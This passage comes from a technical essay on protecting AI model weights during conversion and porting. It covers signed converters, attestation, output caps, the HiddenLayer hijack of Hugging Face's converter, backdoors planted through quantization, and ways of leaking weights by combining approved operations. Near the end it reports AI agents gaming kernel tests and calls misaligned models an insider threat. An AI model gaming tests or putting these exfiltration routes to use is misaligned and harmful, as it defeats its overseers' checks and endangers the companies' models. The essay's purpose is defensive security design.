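        "layers.0.k": [2,6],
        "layers.0.v": [3,7]}}
```

A checker can confirm that this is a pure rearrangement without seeing any weights. Each number from 0 to 7 must appear exactly once, so the converter can't drop or repeat a block. The format also can't express a network address, a calculation or a condition that depends on a weight's value, so an engineer couldn't steal the model by writing a malicious mapping.

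The check doesn't show that the blocks are in the right order, though. All 40,320 arrangements of eight blocks would pass, including the plain cut that puts a key head and a value head in the query matrix. Before reviewers sign a new mapping, they should also require a forward pass with made-up weights, compared with a trusted implementation.

Some conversions need arithmetic, such as rounding to BF16 or adding 1 to a normalisation scale. Even Universal Checkpointing includes a pattern that averages several copies of a parameter. The mapping language could offer these as named operations with their own tests, and reviewers could look more closely at any mapping that uses them.

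### Giving the key only to the converter

Signing the converter does little good if an unsigned program can open the same checkpoint. The files should therefore stay encrypted in storage, and only the approved converter should receive the key.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how to do this for a company that runs its model on somebody else's computers. The company signs an image of a virtual machine, encrypts the model and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The virtual machine gets the key only after proving that it is running the approved image on approved hardware, a process called attestation.

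OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, has published an open specification for the same purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains the exchange. A program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. It replies with signed evidence from the hardware covering the challenge, a measurement of the running software (a kind of fingerprint) and a temporary public key. The broker checks the signatures and confirms that the measurement is on the approved list, then encrypts the model's key so that only the program with the matching private key can open it. An attacker who passes on another machine's evidence receives a key they cannot decrypt.

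A conversion pipeline could work the same way, with the converter's measurement on the approved list. But Siddique warns that a measurement identifies software without showing that it is safe. If an approved program can export weights, it can still do so after attestation, and exporting weights is a converter's whole purpose. Reviewers would therefore have to approve where the converter writes its output and whose key it uses to encrypt that output, so that the inference engine can open the new files but the person who requested them cannot.

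RAND's list of controls includes encrypting weights during generation, in storage and in transit. The SL5 draft goes further and calls for accelerators to re-encrypt data before the host computer can read it.

Temporary copies need the same care. Hugging Face's script works in a temporary folder and deletes it whether or not the conversion succeeds. A power cut would still leave the files behind, so a secure converter should also encrypt them with a key it keeps only in memory. After a crash, nobody could read the leftover files.

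The converter would then write a manifest with the hashes of the old and new tensors, the mapping and the converter. A separate program would check the manifest and sign it. The next job could use the manifest to check its input, so each model would have a record of every change since training. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which a model's producer makes signed claims about the model and users decide whose claims to trust.

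### The output budget

Suppose the final report gives 20 numbers for each of 100 layers, such as R-ratios and largest errors. At four bytes each, they take up 8 KB. An engineer looking for a fault might prefer the raw activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. For eight texts of 4,096 tokens, in a model that is 16,384 numbers wide, one layer's activations in BF16 take up

8 × 4,096 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.07 GB

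With an outbound cap of 1 MB per second, chosen only as an illustration, the transfers from a 2 TB model would take this long:

| Data | Size | Time at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Report on 100 layers | 8 KB | less than 0.01 seconds |
| Activations of one layer | 1.07 GB | 18 minutes |
| Activations of 100 layers | 107 GB | 30 hours |
| Weights, compressed to four bits each | 500 GB | nearly 6 days |
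| Weights in BF16 | 2 TB | 23 days |

This cap would hardly affect the report, but it would give the security team less than a week to notice a thief who compresses the weights. RAND's suggested limit for level 4 is about 800 bytes per second for a model of this size, or 1/1,250 of this cap. At that rate, sending the report would still take only ten seconds, while sending one layer's activations would take more than two weeks.

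A malicious converter could try to hide weights in the reports. Even if every byte of every report were stolen data, leaking the 4-bit model would take about 900 years at 190 jobs a day. The leak would be this slow mainly because the report has a fixed size, so the program that sends it should reject anything longer.

Activations can also reveal weights. The eight texts have 32,768 tokens. Someone who had the inputs and outputs of a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix for all of them would have twice as many equations as unknowns in each column, and could usually solve for the weights, apart from rounding errors. IETF's *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an Internet-Draft that hasn't become a standard, proposes stricter release rules for weights, activations and diagnostic outputs than for a model's ordinary answers.

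### How ready the parts are

Model signing is ready to use. OpenSSF's format covers a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets with a single signature. HiddenLayer says the format works with models of any type and size, supports several key management systems, and comes with a library and a command-line tool. In its 2025 announcement, OpenSSF said support for custom fields would come later. Without custom fields, a pipeline could save the tensor hashes in a separate file and sign it along with the others.

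Build provenance, a signed record of where a program came from, is also in ordinary use, and the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework sets levels of assurance for it. The package page for agentrust-io's *Agent Manifest SDK* shows a related record, which lists the file's hash, the source repository, the exact version of the source and the automated workflow that published the package, and has an entry in a public log. A company could keep a similar private log for its converter. Reviewers could use the record to identify which source code to read, but they would still have to read it.

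Attestation-gated key release is less mature, at least in OPAQUE's version. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest as a developer preview. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration runs both sides in one Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique's trial released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, which shows that the rule works but doesn't test the hardware. All 91 of the specification's tests passed, but they don't include the cryptographic checks on GPUs.

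More testing also won't protect against an attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip, because the broker can't distinguish the attacker's signatures from genuine ones. Pogorelec notes that physical attacks on confidential-computing chips are well documented.

Some companies plan to combine attestation with outside review. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere intends to publish the software that runs its protected inference service. Auditors could then check that it doesn't log, export or leak customers' data, and attestation would show customers that the servers were running the software the auditors read. A converter needs the same combination, although a company might show the code only to auditors it chose.

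### The attack on Hugging Face's converter

In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could take over Hugging Face's conversion service, even though it accepted no code from its users. The service opened pickle files without restrictions, so it ran any instructions they contained.

HiddenLayer first tried a model containing code that printed "hi". The code ran on a local copy of the service, but it changed the file's size, and the converter stopped because the input and output sizes differed by more than 1%. The researchers then added code that replaced the size check, while the converter was running, with a harmless function that also accepted two file names. The conversion then succeeded, both locally and on Hugging Face's own service.

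The service kept its access token in the same sandbox as the converter, and the sandbox could reach the internet. An attacker could have stolen the token and proposed changes to any model on the site as Hugging Face's official bot. Model owners had good reason to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions, including some that Google and Microsoft had accepted.

HiddenLayer also tested a similar service of its own and found that a malicious change stayed in place for later users. An attacker could therefore have altered every model the converter handled afterwards. The researchers stopped before stealing the token or altering anyone's models.

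Trail of Bits had reported the unsafe loading almost a year earlier. Dahlgren and colleagues described how an attacker could upload a malicious model and run code on Hugging Face's site, though they didn't know whether the site used the script. They marked the problem as resolved once Hugging Face added its warning to the command-line version. In that warning, Hugging Face suggests that users who don't trust a file use the hosted service instead, but that service was running the same unsafe code when HiddenLayer tested it.

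The code has since changed. A version from March 2026 loads models in PyTorch's restricted mode, then reopens the converted file and compares every tensor with the original. This is much better, but the restricted mode has had serious flaws, so the service also needs an up-to-date version of PyTorch. The comparison also runs in the same process as the loader, so malicious code that got through could replace it just as HiddenLayer replaced the size check.

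A secure pipeline should separate conversion from checking. The converter would run in a new sandbox each time, without internet access or long-lived passwords. A separate program on another machine would check the output, and only that program could request a signature on the manifest. An attacker would have to compromise both programs to get a false result signed.

### Hostile files and outside software

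A file that contains no code can still exploit bugs in the program that reads it. Trail of Bits found that the safetensors library could miscalculate a tensor's size. For example, a tensor with 2<sup>32</sup> rows and 2<sup>32</sup> columns has 2<sup>64</sup> numbers, but 64-bit arithmetic overflows to 0. Hugging Face fixed this by checking for overflow.

The pipeline should check the signature on a file's manifest before reading the file. It also needs its own list of trusted signers, because an attacker can sign a malicious file with their own key and produce a valid signature. Siddique makes the same point about key-release policies, which is why the broker in his example accepts only a policy known in advance.

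Outside software is harder to control. When Trail of Bits examined the safetensors library's Python package, 11 of its 15 listed dependencies had no version requirement, so an installer could choose an old version with a known flaw. All but the latest version of one dependency had a flaw that let attackers run code. Hugging Face responded by specifying versions. An Internet-Draft by Sharif describes an attack from March 2026 in which a compromised Python package with 97 million monthly downloads intercepted passwords and keys for AI services.

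The usual defense against malicious dependency releases is to fix the exact version and hash of every dependency, build the converter once and sign the result. This keeps new malicious releases from getting in automatically, but it also keeps out security fixes, so someone has to watch for newly discovered flaws and send an updated converter through review. A converter that only copies tensors could avoid much of this work by not using PyTorch.

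### Combining approved operations

An attacker may be able to steal weights using only functions that reviewers have approved. Suppose one function saves part of a tensor as a new tensor, and another reports a tensor's hash. The attacker could save a single BF16 weight as its own tensor and get its hash. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so the attacker could hash them all in advance and look up which one matches. Repeating this would reveal the weights one by one.

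A fixed pipeline can prevent this attack by reporting hashes only for whole tensors from the original model. More generally, it should run its steps in a fixed order and offer users as few choices as possible.

The problem is harder inside an accelerator. Even if the chip runs only signed kernels, an attacker who controls the host computer might run them in an unapproved order. For example, one kernel could decrypt data for a legitimate calculation, and another could copy the result somewhere the host can read it. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent such combinations.

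They suggest two possible answers. The chip's firmware could check that operations arrive in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Or engineers could fuse many operations into a few large kernels and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. Fusing kernels wouldn't require the chip company's help, but it would make the software more complicated.

Resharding and most format conversions only move or round numbers, so they could run on ordinary processors instead. If the whole converter ran inside a protected virtual machine, the host wouldn't choose the order of its steps. This would probably avoid the problem for conversion, though processors with this kind of protection have had security flaws too. Parity tests on a new accelerator have to run on that accelerator, so they can't avoid the problem, and the outbound cap is the last defence for them.

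### Substituted and altered weights

Some attackers want to change a model rather than steal it. HiddenLayer warned that a hijacked converter could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. An owner can't find such a change by looking through the model's billions of numbers, but if the conversion only rearranges them, a second program can compare every number with the original.

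Conversion to a smaller number format gives an attacker more opportunity to tamper with the weights, since nearly every number changes anyway. Sharif cites research from 2025 in which attempts to plant malicious weights in quantized models succeeded 88.7% of the time, and the models passed standard security checks. A pipeline can guard against this by fixing the rounding rule, running two independent converters and requiring identical output. Sharif's draft would also have developers sign both the full-precision and quantized weights.

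None of this helps if someone altered the weights before the conversion, so the training system has to sign the first hashes when it saves the checkpoint.

An attacker could also supply an old checkpoint with a genuine signature, perhaps one from before the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The conversion request should therefore include the manifest's hash as well as the checkpoint's name, and the inference engine should load only models on the current approved list.

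### What an audit can establish

Reviewers auditing a small converter can find every place where it opens a file or a network connection, check that mappings can't contain code, and test how it handles malformed input. Trail of Bits did similar work on safetensors. Its consultants generated random sets of tensors, wrote them to files and confirmed that reading them back gave the same data. They found the library's memory safety strong but its checks on input data weak.

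They also warned that their list of flaws wasn't comprehensive. They reviewed one version of the code, and when they later reviewed Hugging Face's fixes, they looked only at the relevant changes.

Large programs are much harder to audit. Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks on a library that Hugging Face said was about 400 lines. At the same rate, ByteCheckpoint's 20,000 lines would take 100 person-weeks, or about two years for one person, not counting PyTorch. The true figure could be quite different, since some code needs less attention than a file reader. Even so, the estimate is a strong reason to write a small converter for the enclave instead of auditing a general training library.

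An audit of source code also doesn't cover how a company uses the code, so Trail of Bits couldn't rate the severity of the flaw in Hugging Face's converter. Auditors of a weight pipeline would need to examine the whole installation, including its passwords, storage permissions and network connections.

### Whether proof is now practical

Machine-checked proofs about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software with unusual inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

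OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language account, reports that Claude turned the existing tests into formal statements and proved that the programs had no memory errors on any input up to 64 MB. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

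A proof like this would be valuable for the part of a converter that reads untrusted files, but it wouldn't catch a wrong mapping. The plain cut through the attention matrix, for example, reads and writes only the memory it should, and the program finishes normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools look for.

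For a converter, engineers would need to prove that it produces the right output. Claude has done this for a different kind of program, proving that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published specification. A pure rearrangement has an even simpler specification:

output[*i*] = input[π(*i*)] for every position *i*

where π is the mapping, which uses every input position exactly once. Engineers could prove this once for the shared converter, and the result would hold for every mapping that passed the checker.

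They would also want to prove that the program doesn't leak the weights. If two checkpoints have the same names, shapes and number types but different weights, the converter should produce the same file names, file sizes and messages for both, and take the same time. Only the encrypted output, the hashes and the approved test results may differ. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. It rules out a converter that hides weights in an error message, whereas a proof that the program has no memory errors would not.

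*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that writing the right specification is now harder than producing the proof. A proof only shows that the code meets its specification, so someone still has to decide whether π puts the query heads in the right place. The proof also wouldn't rule out a faulty chip or a stolen signing key.

With those limits, machine-checked proof looks practical now for a small converter that runs on one ordinary processor. The 64 MB input limit isn't a serious obstacle, because a converter can copy a large tensor in smaller pieces. Engineers would then have to prove that it joins the pieces correctly. Proving the same things about PyTorch running on thousands of GPUs would be a far larger job, and Anthropic's results don't show that anyone can do it yet.

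## Which of this work still needs a person to have direct access to the weights?

A signed converter can rewrite a checkpoint by itself, but people still have to write the mappings, port models to new chips and find out why a test failed. Engineers often use the real weights for this work because that's easiest. They could do much of it just as well with made-up weights, and for most of the rest, only a program has to read the real ones.

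| Task | Weights it needs | Does a person need to see the real weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing a mapping | Made-up | No |
| Testing components and kernels | Made-up, or from a substitute model | No |
| Resharding or converting the real checkpoint | Real | No |
| Comparing whole models, running benchmarks, measuring each layer | Real | No, only the results |
| Finding a fault that appears only with the real weights | Real | Sometimes |
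| Fixing a chip company's compiler | Usually made-up | Rarely |
| Moving the model to chips at another site | Real | No, but people have to carry and guard an encrypted copy |

### Working with made-up weights

AWS's component tests already use made-up weights. The example in its guide fills a layer with random numbers from a fixed seed, so anyone can repeat the test, and then gives the layer random inputs. NVIDIA's training library can also create a model and fill it with starting values without opening a checkpoint. An engineer can save that model, convert it and look at every number in the result.

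Random weights expose mapping errors well because no two blocks are alike. But standard initialisation usually sets every normalisation scale to 1, so a converter could swap two of these tensors and still pass. The engineer should randomise these scales too.

Most faults in GPU code don't seem to depend on trained weights either. *Racer* (2026) examines 82 bugs in 23 libraries of GPU kernels, 76 of them previously unknown. For 52 of the bugs, the existing tests didn't cover the relevant code, contained the same mistake or made no comparison. Comparing the kernel with an independent reference in the right configuration would expose 40 of those 52. One was a rotary-embedding kernel that paired the wrong numbers. Other bugs depended on the tensor's layout in memory or on a special input. For example, a function that should set small numbers to zero might fail only when a number exactly equals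 the cut-off. An engineer can choose such an input, but a test with the real model might never produce it.

The sizes of the test tensors also matter, because kernels process tensors in fixed-size blocks and faults often appear when the last block is only partly full. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026) planted bugs in kernels and found that sizes chosen to leave the last block partly full exposed 78% of the bugs, with no false alarms on correct kernels.

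Some faults appear only when software loads a checkpoint, but finding them doesn't require the real weights. *Orion* describes training software for Apple's Neural Engine that compiled its programs before loading the saved weights, so the forward pass used the old weights and training broke down within one step. A checkpoint with made-up weights would have revealed the same fault.

### What random weights leave out

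Trained models produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found at most four of these among about 40,000 activations at one point in LLaMA2-7B. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in their layer.

The large activations usually occur at the first token. An attention head has to divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can see. When none of them is useful, a trained head tends to put most of its attention on the first token, and the large activations help it do so.

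Random weights lack this structure because it develops during training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, ranked the first token's activations by size and looked for the largest gap between neighbours. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the ratio across that gap rose from about 1 to about 17 over 143,000 training steps.

In AWS's random example, by contrast, a layer with 16,384 inputs would give outputs with a typical size of 128, and the largest of a million outputs would be only about five times that.

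Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through 24 open models and recorded the largest activation in each. These are some of the results:

| Model | Largest activation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 132 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1,512 |
| Ling-mini, after 20 trillion training tokens | 10,240 |
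| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 |
| Gemma 2 27B | at least 157,696 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 |

The largest FP16 number is 65,504, so both of these Gemma models would overflow on a chip that computes in FP16. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) reports this happening to three 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, which returned NaN for all 1,444 probabilities in FP16 with no error message. A script that recorded the scores without checking for NaN would have marked every answer wrong.

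Attention can overflow even when its inputs look harmless. The score between two tokens is a sum of products, often 128 of them. With ordinary random inputs, the sum is typically about 11 in size. *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports scores as low as −226,360 in the open model Qwen2-7B. Engineers have a reason to risk overflow because storing the scores in FP16 can make attention 10% to 70% faster on Huawei's Ascend chips, the hardware used in the paper.

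Trained weights can also cause problems in BF16. According to *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026), switching the tiny model Pythia-70M from FP32 to BF16 raised its loss from 4.55 to 6.68. Its token scores were around 1,061, where neighbouring BF16 values are 8 apart, but the top two scores differed by only 0.73. An R-ratio wouldn't reveal this problem if the BF16 reference had it too, because the port would get a ratio of about 1 while making much worse predictions than the FP32 model.

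In 8-bit formats, one large activation can make smaller ones round to zero. If a tensor has a single scaling factor and its largest value is 10,000, the available values are about 79 apart, so everything smaller than 39 becomes zero.

How much this matters depends on the chip and the number format. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that FP16 overflow is very rare, and that extreme values typically occupy only 0.1% to 1% of channels, in fixed positions. Overflow is unlikely in a port that stays in BF16, but a port to FP16 or 8-bit hardware could pass every test with random weights and still fail on the real model.

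### Better substitutes

The simplest improvement is to use more extreme inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tests AI-written kernels on inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. The larger inputs exposed rounding problems, and the smaller ones exposed faults near zero.

In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, extreme inputs were the best way to catch bugs that depend on the size of the numbers, such as an attention kernel with a missing scaling factor. But they also caused false alarms in 94% of the checks on correct kernels. This was partly because the checker counted NaN as a failure even when the reference gave NaN for the same input, which should be easy to fix.

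Engineers can also match the test data to the real model. A program in the weight enclave measures the average, spread and largest value in each layer, and an engineer outside generates random data with the same statistics. Cheng and colleagues showed that random data can reproduce an overflow. When they used inputs that averaged 30, each product averaged 900 and the sum of 128 products was about 115,200, so the entire attention output became NaN.

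Matching each tensor separately isn't always enough. Cheng and colleagues found that queries and keys in real models can rise and fall together, or in exactly opposite ways, which makes their products add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a query and a key each have 128 numbers, all either 30 or −30. The score is 115,200 if their signs always agree, which is too large for FP16, but typically only about 10,200 in size if the signs are random. Both cases have the same largest input and can have the same average, so the program should measure the attention scores too.

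A small model that the company trains itself would have the same architecture as the secret one but be worth much less to a thief. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found large activations in models of just 160 and 290 million parameters. But the company can't stop training too soon. McClendon and colleagues also trained a 51-million-parameter model for up to 40,000 steps, and its largest activations never separated clearly from the rest.

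Testing a port on small models can also miss an overflow that occurs in a larger one. The largest activations that Chen and colleagues list for Gemma 2 are 2,992 in the 2-billion-parameter version, 1,656 in the 9-billion version and 157,696 in the 27-billion version, so only the 27-billion version would overflow in FP16.

Anyone can inspect an open model, including the chip company. An engineer could choose Gemma 3 27B as a stress test because its activations are so extreme. But it won't contain a new component that exists only in the secret model, so it makes sense to use a small in-house model as well. None of these studies measures what share of porting faults each substitute would catch, so the real model still needs a final test.

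### Running the real model without showing it to anyone

For that final test, a signed program in the enclave can run the port and the reference on fixed texts, score the benchmarks, measure each layer and send out a short report.

Measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that one program could handle many model designs. They used the same procedure on 27 checkpoints from eight model families without changing any parameters. For four of the models, results from random samples of 1,000 texts stayed close to those from the full 5,000. For a model with 100 layers, recording eight statistics for each of six kinds of activation in each layer gives 4,800 numbers, or about 19 KB.

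The report should treat large activations separately because they can hide faults. Suppose a token has 5,000 activations of about 1 and one of 10,000. BF16 values near 10,000 are 64 apart, so the typical rounding error there is about 18. A bug that changed every ordinary activation by 10% would add an error of only about 7, and the token's R-ratio would be 1.07, well within AWS's limit of 1.2. A second ratio calculated without the largest activation would expose the bug.

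Software can also make some of the decisions that engineers usually make by hand. Facebook updated its recommendation models too often for manual work on each version, according to *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Its software lowered the precision of the slowest operations, measured the error in each layer and raised the precision again where the error was too large. It repeated this until the model met its accuracy target.

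AWS's tools would need changes before they could run this way. The company's rules require the AI agent to show the full output of every script, and its guides include instructions for saving the tensors inside a model. These practices are sensible when the weights are public, but in an enclave the program would have to keep most of that output inside.

### A new architecture every week

Engineers have good reasons to want more freedom than this. Suppose a research team changes its attention design every week. An engineer with direct access can edit the converter in the morning, fix an error and have evaluation results by the afternoon. If each version had to wait 24 hours, as RAND suggests for changes to sensitive interface code, three corrections would take three days. The team uses the results to decide what to train next, so a competitor with looser rules would learn faster.

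The security team has good reasons too. A company can't safely assume that all its engineers are honest, and an engineer who can run any converter can run one that copies the model. So can anyone who steals that engineer's password. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers see an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access. The accused engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it saw no sign of access to model weights, so the case doesn't show that engineers steal models.

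The engineer can find most errors outside the enclave with a made-up checkpoint. If the mapping is a list of block positions, a checker can approve it within seconds, and reviewers need to read only new kinds of operation. New designs tend to start in small models, and under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, lower-risk models can run outside weight enclaves.

The remaining delay depends on how often the shared code has to change. Megatron Bridge and MaxText have public commit histories, so anyone could count how many changes affect only one model's rules and how many affect the shared code. A company could do the same with its own converter before deciding how many reviewers it needs. If nearly all the weekly changes were new rules, the engineers would lose very little time.

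People may also loosen the checks to save time. NVIDIA's loader has an option that accepts a checkpoint with missing tensors and leaves those parts of the model at their starting values. This is useful when a researcher adds a new component to an old model, but it would also let a faulty conversion through, as happened in the expansion described in *Reversible Foundations*. A fixed pipeline could require each request to list every tensor that should be missing.

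### Faults that only the real weights reveal

The strongest case for direct access is a failure that appears only with the real model, after every component has passed with made-up weights and the substitutes have worked. An engineer would normally save some activations, notice something odd, change a line and try again, perhaps 20 times in a day. The engineer often doesn't know what to look for until they see it, and if every attempt needed a newly signed program, a day's work could take weeks. Meanwhile, users might be getting bad answers. During Anthropic's 2025 faults, limits on what engineers could see did slow the diagnosis.

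Reviewers can approve a set of diagnostic queries before anything goes wrong. For each layer, these could report the R-ratio, the number of NaNs, and the size and position of the largest activation. Another query could rerun the model with chosen layers in FP32. If the fault disappears when the first 50 of 100 layers use FP32, the engineer knows to search those 50. Repeated halving can find a single faulty layer in seven runs, without any new code.

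The engineer can then try to reproduce the fault outside. For example, if the queries show that layer 40 receives a value of 200,000 in one channel, they can send the same value through a made-up layer. AWS's guides already describe testing one layer at a time on the chip.

If that doesn't work, a program inside the enclave could narrow down the problem. It would replace half of the layer's real weights with random numbers and check whether the fault was still there. If it was, the program would repeat the process on the remaining real weights. Otherwise, it would restore that half and replace the other. The smallest failing case might contain one block of 128 by 128 real weights, which is 32 KB in BF16, or about one part in 61 million of a trillion-parameter model. Reviewers could reasonably let an engineer see a block of that size. They would have to count every release toward an overall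 limit, since an attacker could keep inventing faults to collect more blocks.

Some faults can't be reduced to a smaller test case, because they depend on the whole model or on an interaction that none of the queries covers. A person probably needs direct access to the weights to debug these. RAND's isolated computer in a guarded room would allow it, with a colleague watching. Under the SL5 draft's stricter rules, even a supervised engineer could use only signed tools in an enclave. A company following the draft would have to accept slower debugging or make a narrow exception.

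If this happens once a year, a guarded room is a minor inconvenience, but if it happens every week, the engineers will need a much faster arrangement. AWS doesn't say how many ports pass every component test and then fail as a whole. Companies that port models regularly could count these cases without revealing anything about their weights.

### The chip company's engineers

A suspected compiler fault goes to the chip company, whose engineers may be the only people with the source code and the tools to see what the compiler did. If they can't examine the failing model, they may have to send back one guess after another.

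They usually need the program much more than the weights. A compiler's choices mostly depend on the operations, tensor shapes, number formats and settings, which stay the same if random numbers replace the weights. The port's engineers should check that the fault still occurs with random weights before sending anything. If it doesn't, they can try the other substitutes.

Facebook's approach also meant it needed the chip vendor's help less often. Anderson and colleagues describe how Facebook moved the parts of the compiler that didn't depend on the chip from the vendor's software into Glow, an open-source compiler its engineers could inspect. Facebook still had to ask the vendor to fix bugs in the vendor's own software, though the vendor could use Facebook's published tests to look for them first. Facebook did this for transparency and to automate the testing, but it would also help protect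 the weights.

Bug reports can leak weights by accident. On Apple's chip, according to *Orion*, the compiler builds the weights into each program, so sending a compiled program to a chip company also sends part of the model. The program also reveals the model's architecture, and the SL5 draft calls for companies to protect research and software that could help an attacker build a similar model. It's safer to send only the failing operations, compiled with random weights.

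Sometimes a visit will still be necessary. Besides the constant escort, Thiergart and colleagues would require a log of everything the visitor did and two authorised people present at all times. A day of debugging could therefore take up a day for two of the company's most trusted employees. That's acceptable for an occasional fault, but not for the first months of a new chip, when there may be several faults a day. Most of that early work should use substitutes anyway.

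### Chips at another site

A new accelerator may be available first in a different data centre, perhaps one that belongs to the chip company. The final tests need the whole model, so a complete copy has to be sent there. A link of 100 gigabits per second could transfer 2 TB in less than three minutes, but a cap on outbound data is meant to prevent such a transfer.

Under the SL5 draft, the copy would have to travel on an encrypted drive, and the people carrying it don't need the key. The company can release the key directly to the accelerators at the new site once they pass attestation. Nobody at either site has to see the weights, but a person still has to decide whether the new site is secure enough to hold them.

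Engineers can postpone the transfer by using substitutes for the model in the earlier tests at the new site. They could also ask the chip company to install a few accelerators at the original site, and then the model might not have to move until the port was finished. A delay of a day or two for one drive wouldn't matter much in a project that takes weeks.

It would matter to a team that wanted every night's checkpoint at both sites, and it could rule out some kinds of training. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and mention sending gradients between sites on physical media once a day, though they call the idea speculative. They also ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand state attackers. The rule might change if the links could. Until then, the engineers have a fair complaint, since the draft could prevent them from using distant sites together.

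### AI agents that port models

AI agents now do much of this work, and they don't necessarily need the weights either. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly rewrites GPU kernels to make them faster. Each version must pass five stages of tests before the system measures its speed. The stages are a quick test on a small input, tests on 8 to 10 tensor sizes in three number formats, tests with extreme values, three runs that must match bit for bit, and tests on awkward sizes such as 1,023 and 4,097. All the inputs are artificial, so the agent can work outside the enclave.

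Agents sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task. *KernelBench-Verified* found kernels that exploited all-positive test inputs. For example, a kernel meant to turn negative numbers into zero could pass by returning its input unchanged. Reversing the signs of the inputs exposed more failures than any of the other changes. Reviewers should therefore hide the final test inputs from the agent, or generate them after it has submitted its code.

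Fast agents strengthen the engineers' complaint about delays. A 24-hour review is tolerable when a port takes a week, but seems unreasonable when an agent finishes the port in an hour. Agents could also make the review much faster. A second agent could read every change, write an independent version of the component for comparison, and plant bugs to see whether the tests catch them. Agents also make it easier to work without the weights, since an agent can spend all night trying to reproduce a fault on made-up data.

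Letting agents approve code without a person wouldn't be an adequate safeguard, though, because a misaligned or compromised model can also be an insider threat, as Thiergart and colleagues point out.
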